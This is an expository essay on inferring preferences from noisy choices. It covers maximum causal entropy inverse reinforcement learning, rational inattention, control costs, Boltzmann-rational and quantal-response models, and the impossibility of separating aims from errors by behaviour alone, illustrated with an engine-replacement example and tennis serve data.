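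The theorem requires the analyst to know the transition probabilities and the expert's true averages, and to forecast each action using only past information. A small sample gives only rough averages, and Ziebart and colleagues would allow for this by penalising large weights. The guarantee covers forecasts of actions in the same environment but not the accuracy of the reward. It can also be more cautious than necessary, because an analyst with good reason to think that the owner does replace worn engines gains nothing from protection against the first policy in the table.

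### Why the first version favoured gambles

Two years before the causal version, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied Jaynes's principle to whole paths, meaning complete sequences of states and actions. If every action has a certain outcome, the probability of a path is proportional to exp(total reward), and the causal model agrees exactly. For random outcomes, the path model multiplies this by the probability of the transitions along the path:

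P(path) ∝ exp(total reward) × product of p(s′|s,a)

This makes risky actions too attractive. Suppose an expert with σ = 1 makes one choice between a safe action that pays 2 and a risky one that pays 0 or 4 with equal chance. Both have an expected payoff of 2, so the causal model gives each a probability of 0.5. In the path model, the safe action has weight e² ≈ 7.4 and the risky one has weight ½e⁰ + ½e⁴ ≈ 27.8, so the risky action has probability 27.8/35.2, or about 0.79.

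The formula gives 98% of the risky action's total weight to the path with a reward of 4, so in the path model someone who takes the risk wins 98% of the time instead of half the time. Ziebart and colleagues describe this as an agent who chooses the next state but incurs a penalty equal to the negative log of its probability. Here the penalty for winning is log 2 ≈ 0.69, so the expert appears able to secure a reward of 4 for a penalty of 0.69, which no real policy can do.

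Even if the analyst fixes the odds, maximising the entropy of the whole path still favours actions with uncertain outcomes. Gleave and Toyer show that path entropy is the sum of the entropy of the choices and the entropy of the transitions, so an action gets a bonus for the uncertainty of its outcome. In the example the bonus is log 2, which would make the risky action twice as likely as the safe one. Causal entropy avoids this bonus because it includes only the entropy of the choices.

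Gleave and Toyer illustrate the bias with a simplified version of an example from Ziebart's *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). An agent can take a long route that always reaches a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise gives a reward of −100. If the discount factor is small enough, the path model favours the shortcut, even though the long route always has the higher expected return.

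The bias also distorts the inferred reward. If a real expert takes the safe and risky actions equally often, an analyst using the path model would have to conclude that the expert dislikes the risky action by an extra 1.33 to cancel the bias.

Ziebart and colleagues compared the two models in a pursuit game with three agents on a four-by-four grid, where each attempted move succeeded with a probability between 0.2 and 1. For each of six settings of the game, they trained the models on five sequences of 40 steps and tested them on a sixth. The causal model consistently predicted the agents' actions better. The data were simulated with plenty of randomness in the moves, and the path model should do worst in this kind of setting.

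The problem has not entirely gone away. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024), which extends the method to large populations of interacting agents, corrects a published formula that uses the immediate reward instead of the soft action value. Guided cost learning, one of the methods that brought maximum entropy to robotics tasks, starts from the path model, and Gleave and Toyer consider it well founded only where outcomes are certain. Treating outcomes as certain may be a fair approximation for a robot arm in a simulator, but it is less suitable for an engine that wears out at random.

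### Other ways to measure spread

Even with the causal version, an analyst who wants to assume nothing beyond the data still has to decide what counts as a separate action. If she knows nothing about the owner, listing replacement in bay 1 and replacement in bay 2 as two actions raises the probability she assigns to replacement, just as the second cup of coffee did for coffee. She can avoid this by measuring spread relative to a baseline policy instead of a uniform one, as relative-entropy methods do, but Sanghvi and colleagues note that analysts generally do not know the baseline.

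She also has to choose the measure of spread. Jaynes used Shannon's entropy, −Σ p log p. Another candidate is a member of the family named after the physicist Constantino Tsallis, ½(1 − Σ p²). It too is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Maximising Σ p(a)x(a) plus this entropy gives

p(a) = max(x(a) − τ, 0)

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Machine learning calls this rule sparsemax. With two actions, the better one has probability ½ + d/2, where d is the difference in value, until d reaches 1. Beyond that the expert never takes the worse action.

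With this entropy and the same costs, the owner in the engine problem never replaces a good engine and replaces 56% of worn ones. Under Shannon's entropy, the owner replaces 17.5% of good engines and 47.5% of worn ones. The predictions differ even though both models use the same reward, discount factor and principle of maximum entropy.

Ruling out bad actions is useful when there are many of them. Suppose a driver has one good action and 100 bad ones, each worse by 4. The logit rule gives each bad action a probability below 1%, but together they come to 65%. Sparsemax gives them all probability zero. However, it has the same drawback that made the model of perfect choice unusable. If the log contained a single replacement of a good engine, the likelihood would be zero at these costs.

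Jaynes's principle does not determine which entropy to use, because each entropy corresponds to a different way of scoring forecasts. Shannon's entropy is the expected log-loss of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. The Tsallis entropy above is half the same forecaster's expected Brier score, which is the squared distance between the forecast and what happened. A forecaster who gives zero probability to an action that then occurs has an infinite log-loss but a Brier score of at most 2. An analyst who prefers Shannon's entropy therefore assumes, among other things, that she should never give an action zero probability.

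### Do people value entropy?

Rawat and Rust object that it is unclear why people should care about the entropy of their policies. In a random utility model, people care about a policy only for the rewards it brings. The objection is a serious problem for anyone who takes the entropy bonus literally. An owner who tosses a coin to decide whether to replace a worn engine gains nothing from the toss, unless entropy stands for something else that matters to him, such as the cost of information.

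The objection does not apply when entropy is used as a rule of inference. Someone who assigns a probability of one sixth to each face of a die is describing her own ignorance, not attributing a preference to the die. Ziebart and colleagues likewise treat the utilities in their model as "potentials for inferring a probability distribution over decisions".

One of their experiments supports this reading. They simulated mechanics who had to repair a car that would not start by testing and replacing parts. Each mechanic computed the hard action values, added normally distributed noise and took the action with the highest total, so entropy played no part in his decisions. The maximum causal entropy model still predicted the mechanics' actions better than a model based on past frequencies, even when it had a tenth as much training data. This shows that the method can predict agents who do not value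 randomness, although the frequency model was a weak baseline because it ignored the costs and profits of each repair.

The reply is weaker when the analyst wants a counterfactual. Suppose the price of a replacement engine doubles. She does not know the owner's average costs at the new price, so she has nothing to match and Jaynes's principle gives her no prediction. She can keep the old weights, change the price and solve the soft Bellman equation again, but then she is assuming that the owner will respond to the new price as if he traded cost against entropy at the old rate. This assumption about the owner needs a reason, such as hidden payoffs or costly information. Gleave and Toyer say only that the similarity between the soft and ordinary Bellman equations makes it "(somewhat) justified" to read the multipliers as reward weights.

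Much recent work also departs from the original argument by replacing the weighted sum of features with a neural network. Gleave and Toyer note that the feature-matching justification then no longer holds, although the method still seems to work well in practice. The analyst is simply fitting a logit model of the expert by maximum likelihood, as Rust did with Zurcher, and has to defend the model as a description of the expert's behaviour.

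## Randomness from costly information and costly control

People care about effort, and entropy can measure it, even if Rawat and Rust are right to doubt that people care about the entropy of their policies. Suppose the engine's owner can be certain whether an engine is worn only by taking it apart. If he only listens to it, he will replace some good engines and keep some worn ones. His choices vary because he decided that a more thorough inspection was not worth the effort. Economists call this rational inattention, a theory that Christopher Sims introduced in 1998.

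### Buying information

*Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) applies the theory to a choice among a few actions. The chooser starts with prior beliefs about the state, gets any signal about it he likes, however vague or detailed, and then takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Getting the signal lowers his payoff by σ times its mutual information with the state, which is the average amount by which the signal lowers the entropy of his beliefs. If he learned by asking yes-or-no questions, and each one lowered his payoff by the same amount, his total loss would be roughly proportional to the mutual information.

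He never buys two different signals that lead to the same action, because telling them apart costs something and changes nothing. The analyst can therefore skip the signals and work with his choices. Let u(a,s) be the payoff of action a in state s, P(a|s) the probability that he takes it there, and p0(a) the average of that probability over all states, weighted by his prior. The cost of his information is then

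σ × average over states of Σ P(a|s) log[P(a|s)/p0(a)]

This is zero if he behaves the same way in every state, and it grows as his behaviour depends more on the state. For a given p0, he solves the following problem in each state:

maximise Σ P(a|s) [u(a,s) + σ log p0(a) − σ log P(a|s)]

This is the maximum-entropy problem again, with σ log p0(a) added to each payoff. The solution is a logit rule weighted by the average probabilities:

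P(a|s) = p0(a) exp(u(a,s)/σ) / Σ p0(b) exp(u(b,s)/σ)

He also chooses p0 to maximise the average over states of σ log Σ p0(b) exp(u(b,s)/σ). An action that looks good beforehand gets a high p0, so he often takes it even in states where its utility is low. If all the actions look alike beforehand, the weights are equal and cancel, which leaves the ordinary logit rule.

Matějka and McKay thus derive the logit rule without Gumbel shocks, for which they see no clear economic or psychological justification. They acknowledge that their result instead depends crucially on the cost function.

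### How the prior shifts the choices

A one-off version of the engine problem shows the weights at work. Suppose the right action (keeping a good engine or replacing a worn one) is worth 1 more than the wrong one, and σ = 1. The owner knows the share g of engines that are good but not the condition of the one in front of him. He chooses p, his average probability of keeping, to maximise

g log(pe + 1 − p) + (1 − g) log(p + (1 − p)e)

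where e ≈ 2.718. Setting the derivative to zero gives p = (g(e + 1) − 1)/(e − 1), or the nearer of 0 and 1 if this falls outside that range.

| Share of engines that are good | Average probability of keeping | Probability of keeping a good engine | Probability of keeping a worn engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| 70% | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

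The payoffs are the same in every row, yet the owner keeps 27% of worn engines in the first row and 84% in the third. Once more than 73% of engines are good, he stops inspecting them and keeps them all. In the rows where he does inspect, the prior changes how often he reaches each conclusion, but he is always 73% sure of being right when he acts.

Inattention also avoids an awkward feature of the other two accounts, in which listing replacement in bay 1 and replacement in bay 2 as separate actions makes replacement more likely. Matějka and McKay show that a chooser who knows that two actions always have the same payoff treats them as one and splits that single action's probability between them.

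Other cost functions give other choice rules. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) show in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that, for a single fixed prior, a suitable cost function can reproduce any random utility model with additive shocks. This makes it harder to distinguish rational inattention from random utility.

### Why inattentive people repeat themselves

Steiner, Stewart and Matějka (2016), in *Rational Inattention Dynamics*, extend the model to repeated choices in a changing world. They again find Rust's dynamic logit rule with an extra term added to each payoff. This term, which they call a predisposition, can depend on the chooser's past actions but not directly on the true state.

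If the state tends to persist, the predisposition favours repeating the last action. Suppose a shopper chooses between two brands each month. The better brand is worth 1 more to her, σ = 1, and the brand that is better this month has a 90% chance of being better next month. She learns nothing for free and, for simplicity, cares only about the current month. When she buys a brand, she is 73% sure that it is the better one, as the engine owner was. A month later she is only 68% sure, and with that prior her average probability of buying the same brand again is 0.9. She repeats her choice 96% of the time if her brand is still better, and 77% of the time if the other brand is now better.

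An ordinary logit model with a switching cost of 2.2 could fit these choices perfectly. But suppose the better brand is now drawn afresh each month. The shopper's last purchase is then no guide to which brand is better this month, so she repeats it only half the time. The model with a fixed switching cost predicts 86%. Steiner and colleagues warn that dynamic logit in general predicts an inattentive person's behaviour correctly as long as the problem stays the same, but that a change in payoffs or in how the state evolves usually changes the predispositions too.

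Choosers who look ahead have further reasons for inertia. In a two-period example, Steiner and colleagues find that the chooser learns more in the first period, because the information will be useful twice. She then has less reason to learn in the second, so she never switches, and her second choice is on average worse than her first. They also find that promising people free information can lead them to learn less for themselves, sometimes so much less that their choices become less accurate. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* reports a laboratory test of a related model. When subjects expected more free information later, they gathered less themselves if the states were equally likely at the outset, but more if one state was likelier. Both results fit that model's predictions qualitatively.

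### Costs of control

A person may know exactly what to do and still find it hard to do it reliably. Lars-Göran Mattsson and Jörgen Weibull modelled this in 2002 as the effort of steadying a trembling hand. The chooser sees the state but has a default distribution d(a) over actions, and he pays for departing from it. In each state he solves

maximise Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) − σ Σ π(a|s) log[π(a|s)/d(a)]

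and the answer is π(a|s) ∝ d(a) exp(Q(s,a)/σ), the same weighted rule with d in place of p0.

If the default gives every action the same probability, the penalty is σ times the gap between the largest possible entropy and the entropy of the chooser's actions. Maximising reward minus this penalty is the same as maximising reward plus an entropy bonus, apart from a constant. The bonus that Rawat and Rust found puzzling can therefore be interpreted as the chooser finding precision tiring, rather than enjoying randomness. In the repeated engine problem with σ = 1, an owner with control costs makes the same choices and has the same recorded costs as the owner with hidden payoffs. Starting from a good engine, he also has an expected effort penalty of 1.35. Whether the noise helps or harms the chooser therefore depends on which explanation is assumed, even when the choices are identical.

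Steiner and colleagues prove that every rational inattention problem is equivalent to a control problem in which the chooser first picks the best default and is then penalised for departing from it. In *Control costs, rational inattention, and retail price dynamics*, Costain, Nakov and Rodari (2021) use a version of this equivalence to build a control-cost model of shop prices that approximates rational inattention and is easier to solve.

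The two models make different predictions when the default is fixed. In the one-off engine problem, an owner with a permanent 50–50 default keeps 73% of good engines and 27% of worn ones, regardless of how common good engines are. An inattentive owner adjusts his default, so his choices move down the rows of the table as the share of good engines rises. An analyst who knows that behaviour follows a weighted logit rule therefore still needs to know whether the weights will change.

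### Testing the theory in the laboratory

The theory claims that people choose how much to learn and that the cost of learning is proportional to mutual information. The second claim, known as Shannon costs, is much stronger. Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested the two separately. They showed students 100 red and blue balls on a screen and rewarded them for choosing the action that suited the number of red ones. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count could have been right every time. In two of the four experiments, students earned points that raised their chance of winning a fixed prize, so the experimenters didn't need to know how much they valued different sums of money. The other two paid cash. Each student faced the same problem 50 to 75 times, which let the experimenters estimate choice probabilities in each state.

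Dean and Neligh tested whether attention responds to the options on offer. The screen showed 49 or 51 red balls with equal probability. Option a always paid 50 points, while b paid a little more with 51 red balls and less with 49, so finding out the number was hardly worth the effort. They then added option c, which paid 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. This made it worth looking closely, and students who found 51 red balls had reason to pick b. Across 28 students, the probability of choosing b when there were 51 red balls rose from 28% to 56%. If attention were fixed, adding an option could never make an existing one more likely to be chosen, whether the noise came from random utility or from blurred perception.

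In another experiment, 52 students only had to say which of the two states they were seeing, for a reward of 5, 40, 70 or 95 points. If people weigh accuracy against the cost of information, whatever form that cost takes, their accuracy should not fall as the reward rises. Accuracy rose from 67% at 5 points to 75% at 95, and 81% of the students showed no significant violation of either this condition or the requirement that they use their information sensibly. Dean and Neligh admit that the test is undemanding.

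Shannon costs fit the same data poorly. With two equally likely states, they imply that the log odds of a correct answer equal the reward divided by σ. The 67% accuracy at 5 points gives a σ of about 7, which predicts accuracy well over 99.9% at 95 points. The observed accuracy there was 75%, which would require a σ of about 86. Averaging over people with different costs could explain some of this weak response to rewards, so Dean and Neligh also compared each student's accuracy at pairs of reward levels. Of 221 comparisons, 66 showed a significantly slower response than Shannon costs predict, and only 8 showed a faster one.

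The prediction about confidence held up somewhat better. A third experiment raised the prior probability of one state from 50% to as much as 85%. Under Shannon costs, students should remain as confident in their answers as they were at 50% until the prior exceeds that confidence, then stop looking and always give the more likely answer. About 30% of those who should have stopped looking did so completely, compared with at most 13% of those who should have continued. Among students who should have continued, average confidence differed from its earlier value at the 10% significance level in only one of six comparisons.

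Shannon costs again failed to predict behaviour when Dean and Neligh used many possible numbers of red balls but paid students only for identifying which side of a threshold near 50 the number was on. Mutual information does not depend on how alike two states look, so the 23 students should have made errors equally often with 51 and 60 red balls, which had the same payoffs. Instead, their accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points for each ball further from 50. In the engine problem, an owner would similarly overlook slight wear more often than severe wear, even when both call for replacement.

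The published article, Dean and Neligh (2023), reaches the same overall conclusions. Sims also proposed a version of the theory in which people have a fixed capacity for information. In *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026) point out that a fixed capacity rules out any change in accuracy in experiments like the one with four rewards. They reject fixed capacity for that experiment and for tasks that involve recognising shapes or counting balls. They could not reject it for a task in which Dewan and Neligh (2020) asked people to judge an angle, perhaps because extra effort does little to improve such judgements.

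### Repairing the cost function

Dean and Neligh tried two ways of slowing the model's response to rewards. One raises mutual information to a power, so that each further unit of information costs more than the last. The other replaces Shannon's entropy with a more general family of entropies that has one additional parameter. To capture how much harder it is to tell similar states apart, they followed Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford in adding a separate cost for distinguishing neighbouring states, such as 50 and 51 red balls.

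They fitted these costs jointly to the experiments with four rewards and with many states, and compared them by the Akaike criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. Shannon costs scored 1,681, and adding neighbours alone barely helped, at 1,675. Combining neighbours with the power function or the general entropy fitted both sets of data much better, at 647 and 624 respectively. But the extra parameters were unstable. The estimated power was 4.2 for the experiment with four rewards and 0.9 for the one with many states, where the rewards did not vary, so it is not safe to apply the estimate from one task to another.

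With the power function alone, Matějka and McKay's result largely holds. They note that only the marginal cost of information affects how choices vary across states, so choices within a single problem still follow the weighted logit rule. However, the σ in that rule now depends on the problem and rises with the stakes. A σ estimated from cheap engine repairs would then be too low for expensive ones, and a counterfactual that used it would understate the noise in the owner's choices.

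### Inferring what an inattentive expert wants

An analyst who wants to recover an inattentive expert's reward has to separate what he values from what he expected to find. Under Shannon costs this is simple if she knows the true state each time he acts. Taking logs of the weighted rule for two actions gives

log[P(a|s)/P(b|s)] = log[p0(a)/p0(b)] + [u(a,s) − u(b,s)]/σ

The analyst can estimate p0 from how often the owner takes each action overall. When 70% of engines are good, the log odds of keeping are 3.63 for a good engine, 1.63 for a worn one and 2.63 overall. Subtracting the overall figure gives 1 and −1, the true differences in payoff. With the ordinary logit rule, she would treat 1.63 as the payoff difference for a worn engine and wrongly conclude that the owner prefers to keep worn engines.

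William Hoiles, Vikram Krishnamurthy and Kunal Pattanayak made an early attempt at inverse reinforcement learning for inattentive agents in 2020, using comments on YouTube videos. They treated groups of viewers as rationally inattentive and tested whether any utility function, combined with a limit on attention, could explain their commenting. They found that at least one could for most groups, but many others may fit the data equally well.

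Researchers have applied similar tests to machines. In a 2025 study described by Caplin and colleagues, researchers varied the penalties for errores used to train an algorithm that learns to identify pneumonia in chest x-rays. The algorithm's answers were consistent with costly learning but not with a fixed capacity, as in most of the human experiments.

These methods work best when the analyst knows more than the expert did when he acted. An experimenter knows how many balls are red, and a medical dataset can supply the correct diagnosis. Rust's records were less helpful because they gave the mileage of each bus, which Harold Zurcher could read himself, but not the internal condition of the engine, which he would have had to pay to discover.

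## Randomness as mistakes

An inattentive owner who keeps a worn engine is acting reasonably, because a better inspection would have cost him more than it saved. Another owner might know that the engine is worn and want to keep his costs down, but still leave it in the bus because he miscalculated. His choice is a mistake, since nothing he values explains it.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) accept that choices are often a fair guide to preferences, but point out that someone who misses an achievable goal did not necessarily want to miss it. They also cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The digits are unrelated to the goods, so neither hidden payoffs nor the cost of information offers an obvious explanation.

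### Costlier mistakes are rarer

The standard model of mistakes keeps the logit rule but applies it to the hard action values. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), assume that the expert is trying to maximise his total reward, that his policy does not change over time, and that he is more likely to take an action the higher its value:

π(a|s) = exp(αQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(αQ(s,b))

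Here Q is the hard action value, and α measures the analyst's confidence in the expert's ability to choose well, so 1/α is the noise scale σ. Machine learning researchers call such an expert Boltzmann rational, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, whose formula for the energies of particles has the same form. Ramachandran and Amir chose the exponential because it meets their assumptions and is "easy to reason with", but offer no evidence that people err in this way. It does have the plausible consequence that worse mistakes are less frequent. With σ = 1, the engine's owner makes the wrong choice for 44% of worn engines, where the mistake loses him 0.24, but for only 20% of good ones, where it loses him 1.38.

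Ramachandran and Amir's method starts with a prior distribution over possible rewards and updates it after seeing the expert's choices. Suppose the analyst thinks that a replacement is equally likely to cost 2 or 3, and then sees the owner replace six out of ten worn engines. The model's probability of replacing a worn engine is 0.56 if the cost is 2 and 0.41 if it is 3. These choices are therefore about twice as likely at the lower cost, which now has a probability of two-thirds. In larger problems the analyst has to solve the ordinary Bellman equation for many candidate rewards. Ramachandran and Amir save time by moving between candidates in small steps and solving the equation again only when the old policy is no longer the best.

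"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its method on random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of simulated expert. One was a Q-learning agent stopped before it had finished learning, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Neither drew its errors from the exponential formula, yet the method recovered the rewards much more accurately than Ng and Russell's original algorithm. The comparison favoured the new method, because Ng and Russell's algorithm assumes an expert who never errs.

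### An owner who does not expect to err

The Boltzmann rule has the same form as the logit rule from hidden payoffs or maximum entropy, but those accounts use soft action values, which already allow for noise in later choices. The engine example shows how much this difference matters. All three owners below have σ = 1 and start with a good engine.

| Owner | Value of a good engine over a worn one | Good engines replaced | Worn engines replaced | Average discounted cost |
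|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errs without expecting to | 1.38 | 20.1% | 56.0% | 8.34 |
| Errs and expects to | 1.22 | 19.0% | 52.5% | 8.25 |
| Responds to hidden payoffs | 1.00 | 17.5% | 47.5% | 8.15 |

The Boltzmann-rational owner in the first row makes each decision as if all his later decisions will be perfect. He expects to pay 6.21 in total but pays 8.34 on average. He also overrates good engines, because he ignores the chance that he will later replace one by mistake, which wastes much more than keeping a worn one by mistake. An owner who foresees his own mistakes values good engines less, so he replaces fewer worn ones. The owner with hidden payoffs replaces fewer still, because the shocks make a worn engine less of a burden to him.

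The three models agree only when an action has no effect on the future, since its value is then just its immediate reward. Writers often blur the distinction between them. Armstrong and Mindermann, for example, apply the term "Boltzmann-rational" to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which uses soft values. An analyst who mistakes one model for another will misjudge the reward.

### Mistakes in games

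Expecting errors matters even more when other people are involved. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, model players who choose better actions more often than worse ones and know that their opponents do the same. A quantal response equilibrium is a set of choice probabilities in which every player responds noisily to the others' noisy behaviour. As the noise in the logit version goes to zero, the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others'.

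Suppose Ann and Ben each show heads or tails. Ann wins 4 if both show heads and 1 if both show tails, and Ben wins 1 if the coins differ. In the Nash equilibrium, Ann shows heads 50% of the time and Ben 20%. The size of Ann's prize for heads affects only Ben's behaviour in this equilibrium, because Ann's probabilities have to leave Ben indifferent. In the logit quantal response equilibrium with σ = 1, Ann shows heads 72% of the time and Ben 39%. Ann favours heads because of the larger prize. Ben expects this and leans towards tails, but he errs so often that heads still has the higher expected payoff for Ann.

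*Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) extends the idea to games with several moves. It treats each decision point as if a separate player controlled it, so a player expects her later self, as well as her opponents, to make errors. The engine problem has only one player, and applying this model to it gives the owner described in the second row of the table.

The approach fits many laboratory experiments, but Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showed that a good fit may be little evidence for it. If the analyst can choose the distribution of the errors freely, a quantal response equilibrium can reproduce any behaviour in any one-shot game, even under strong restrictions. A later textbook chapter, *Quantal Response Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games*, argues in response that the theory does restrict the data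 once the response functions satisfy a few axioms, such as that players choose better actions more often than worse ones. In Ann and Ben's game, that axiom alone requires Ann to show heads more than half the time and Ben between 20% and 50% of the time, which rules out 85% of the possible combinations. The theory is therefore testable only if the analyst specifies in advance what the errors look like.

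### Errors that follow a pattern

The Boltzmann rule draws a new error for every decision, but real mistakes often have a lasting cause, such as limited foresight. If the engine's owner considers only the current period's costs and otherwise follows the Boltzmann rule with σ = 1, he replaces 12% of good engines and 27% of worn ones. If he also considers the next period, he replaces 17.5% and 47.5%. With three periods, he replaces 21% and 58%, close to the figures for an owner with unlimited foresight.

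The figures for two periods match those of the owner with hidden payoffs to within a tenth of a percentage point. The match is a coincidence of the numbers in the example, but it shows that an owner who looks one period ahead and often slips can leave nearly the same record as one who plans for the whole future and never makes a mistake.

Planning can be limited in ways other than depth. Someone might stop after examining a fixed number of possible futures, and his errors would then depend on which ones he happened to examine. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Andreas Hula and colleagues used simple economic games to infer how far ahead people plan and how impulsive they are. Chris Cundy and Daniel Filan modelled people who plan in a hierarchy, working out large steps before small ones.

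Errors can also persist as habits. Suppose the owner has got used to keeping worn engines and keeps 20 in a row. Under the Boltzmann rule, with his true costs and σ = 1, the probability of this is 0.44^20, or about one in 14 million. An analyst who uses that rule will conclude that he prefers to keep worn engines. If her model allowed for a habit that he forms once and then follows, 20 keeps would be hardly less probable than one. Armstrong and Mindermann credit Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman with showing in 2015 that repeated mistakes distort inference in this way. Evans and his colleagues inferred people's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning and overweighting immediate rewards.

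A third kind of lasting error is a false belief. Suppose a good engine has a 50% chance of wearing out each period, but its owner thinks the chance is more than 89%. His best plan, given this belief, is never to replace an engine, because he expects a new one to wear out almost at once. An analyst who assumes the owner knows the true odds will infer that a replacement costs him at least 2.64, when it costs 2.

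### What tennis professionals get wrong

If the analyst knows the reward, she can infer the beliefs instead. Tennis suits this approach because a server presumably wants to win. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) used the Match Charting Project, a crowdsourced record of professional matches. They downloaded 3,587 matches with about 548,000 serves and focused on ten pairings of elite men on hard courts, with between 1,050 and 2,372 serves for each pairing.

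A tennis server can aim at the receiver's left, right or body, and he must vary his aim to stay unpredictable. In a Nash equilibrium, every direction must give him the same chance of winning the game at every score. If one direction were better, he should use it more. Anderson and colleagues estimated how likely each serve was to land in, and how likely the server then was to win the rally, given the score and the directions of his last two first serves. They used these estimates to compute the best serving plan against a receiver who keeps playing as before.

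| Server and receiver | Chance of winning a service game, as played | With the best plan for each point | With the best plan for the whole game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71% | 92% | 92% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 85% | 93% | 94% |
| Federer to Djokovic | 82% | 87% | 88% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 86% | 87% |
| Sampras to Agassi | 87% | 95% | 95% |

They extended the analysis to 99 combinations of server, receiver and court surface, including women and less successful players. The best plan raised the chance of winning a game by an average of 26% of its original value, and weaker servers gained the most. The gains are large partly because the scoring system magnifies small advantages. A player who wins 55% of points wins 62% of games.

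To find out what kind of error caused the losses, Anderson and colleagues fitted three models, in which the server plans for the current serve, the current point and the whole game respectively. In each model they allowed for random slips of the Gumbel type and estimated the server's beliefs about how each serve would turn out. The main problem is that these beliefs are wrong, although the players serve almost optimally given them. For instance, Nadal's serves to Federer look like the best plan for the whole game only under beliefs that imply he would win 64% of his service games, when he won 79%. The slips were small in every model, and limited foresight matters less than beliefs because the best plan for each point does almost as well as the best plan for the game.

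This conclusion depends partly on how the models divide errors between beliefs and slips. They have 32 parameters for beliefs and only one for slips, so they have far more ways to explain an odd serve by a belief than by a slip. But the fitting procedure penalises beliefs that disagree with how the serves turned out, and the fitted models still had wrong beliefs rather than larger slips.

The size of the losses is also open to question. Receivers would eventually notice a new serving pattern and adapt to it, so Anderson and colleagues do not advise players to use their plans. Chance errors in the estimated probabilities could produce false gains, so they tested the plans on 500 random variations of those probabilities. The plans still won more games than the players' own serving. A referee objected that players know things that are missing from the data, such as how tired they are. Anderson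 and colleagues reply that if a plan that ignores this knowledge still wins more often on average, the players are not choosing their best response.

Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, found that professionals do play close to equilibrium. Across nearly half a million serves in over 3,000 matches, win rates fit the theory very closely for men and somewhat less well for women. Differences in method may explain much of the disagreement. When Anderson and colleagues left the directions of earlier serves out of their analysis, they could reject equal chances of winning the point for only two of the ten pairings. The evidence that the very best players choose imperfectly is therefore strong only if one accepts the more detailed model.

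### Why behaviour cannot separate aims from errors

Anderson and colleagues could infer beliefs because they took the reward as given. A server who also likes hitting spectacular aces, or who wants to spare his shoulder, would look mistaken in their models even if he were getting what he wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this difficulty is general. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases. The analyst sees only the behaviour and has to infer both. If the engine's owner always keeps good engines and always replaces worn ones, many combinations of reward and planner fit that behaviour.

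| What the owner wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Low costs | Takes the best action for his aim |
| High costs | Takes the worst action for his aim |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit |
| To carry out this exact routine | Takes whatever pays most at once |

For any reward, there is a planner that turns it into the observed behaviour. More observations do not help identify the reward, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the analyst already knows what the person would do in every situation. This ambiguity is worse than the usual one in inverse reinforcement learning, which an analyst can reduce by watching an optimal expert in many environments.

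Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a combination of reward and planner by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. We can compute the behaviour from any such combination in one short step, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour. The explanations by habit and by routine consist of little more than the behaviour, so they are about as simple as possible. The explanation that the owner wants high costs and always fails is almost exactly as simple as the explanation that the owner wants low costs and succeeds, because its program needs only two extra minus signs.

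They also argue that the explanation most people would accept is probably more complex than these, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, and people disagree about what counts as a bias, both across cultures and with their own earlier judgements. This claim about complexity is a conjecture and the weakest part of the argument. The shortest program that predicts what an owner does at every possible price might well contain his costs and an instruction to minimise them. But even if the sensible explanation is as simple as any other, so is its reversal, and the analyst still cannot use simplicity to determine whether the owner wants to save money or waste it.

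One defence of Occam's razor is that the length of a program depends on the programming language, so the sensible explanation could be the shortest in a contrived language. Armstrong and Mindermann grant this and claim their result only for reasonable languages, though nobody has made "reasonable" fully precise. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem. Requiring the reward and the planner to be about equally complex would exclude the explanations by habit and by routine, but explanations that use habit in some situations and routine in the rest could take their place.

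Another proposal treats biases as the best use of limited time and brainpower, much as rational inattention does. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this approach extremely difficult in practice. They add that it would justify a bias by its usefulness in the environment where humans evolved, even though what people want is not what evolution selected for.

The better reply is that nobody has to infer an expert's aims from behaviour and simplicity alone. People often agree when they judge each other's aims and errors, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and think the way forward is to find a minimal set of them. Every model of noisy choice includes such assumptions. Rust assumed that Zurcher did his job well, and Ramachandran and Amir assumed that their expert was trying to maximise his reward.

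*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses examples of behaviour with known rewards instead of assumptions about people's errors. A model trained on these examples learns how behaviour and reward are related. With enough examples, it makes the best possible inference for the kind of behaviour it was trained on, and it came close to the maximum score on an earlier benchmark of biased agents. The method requires people to behave the same way in use as in training, so a new bias could mislead it.

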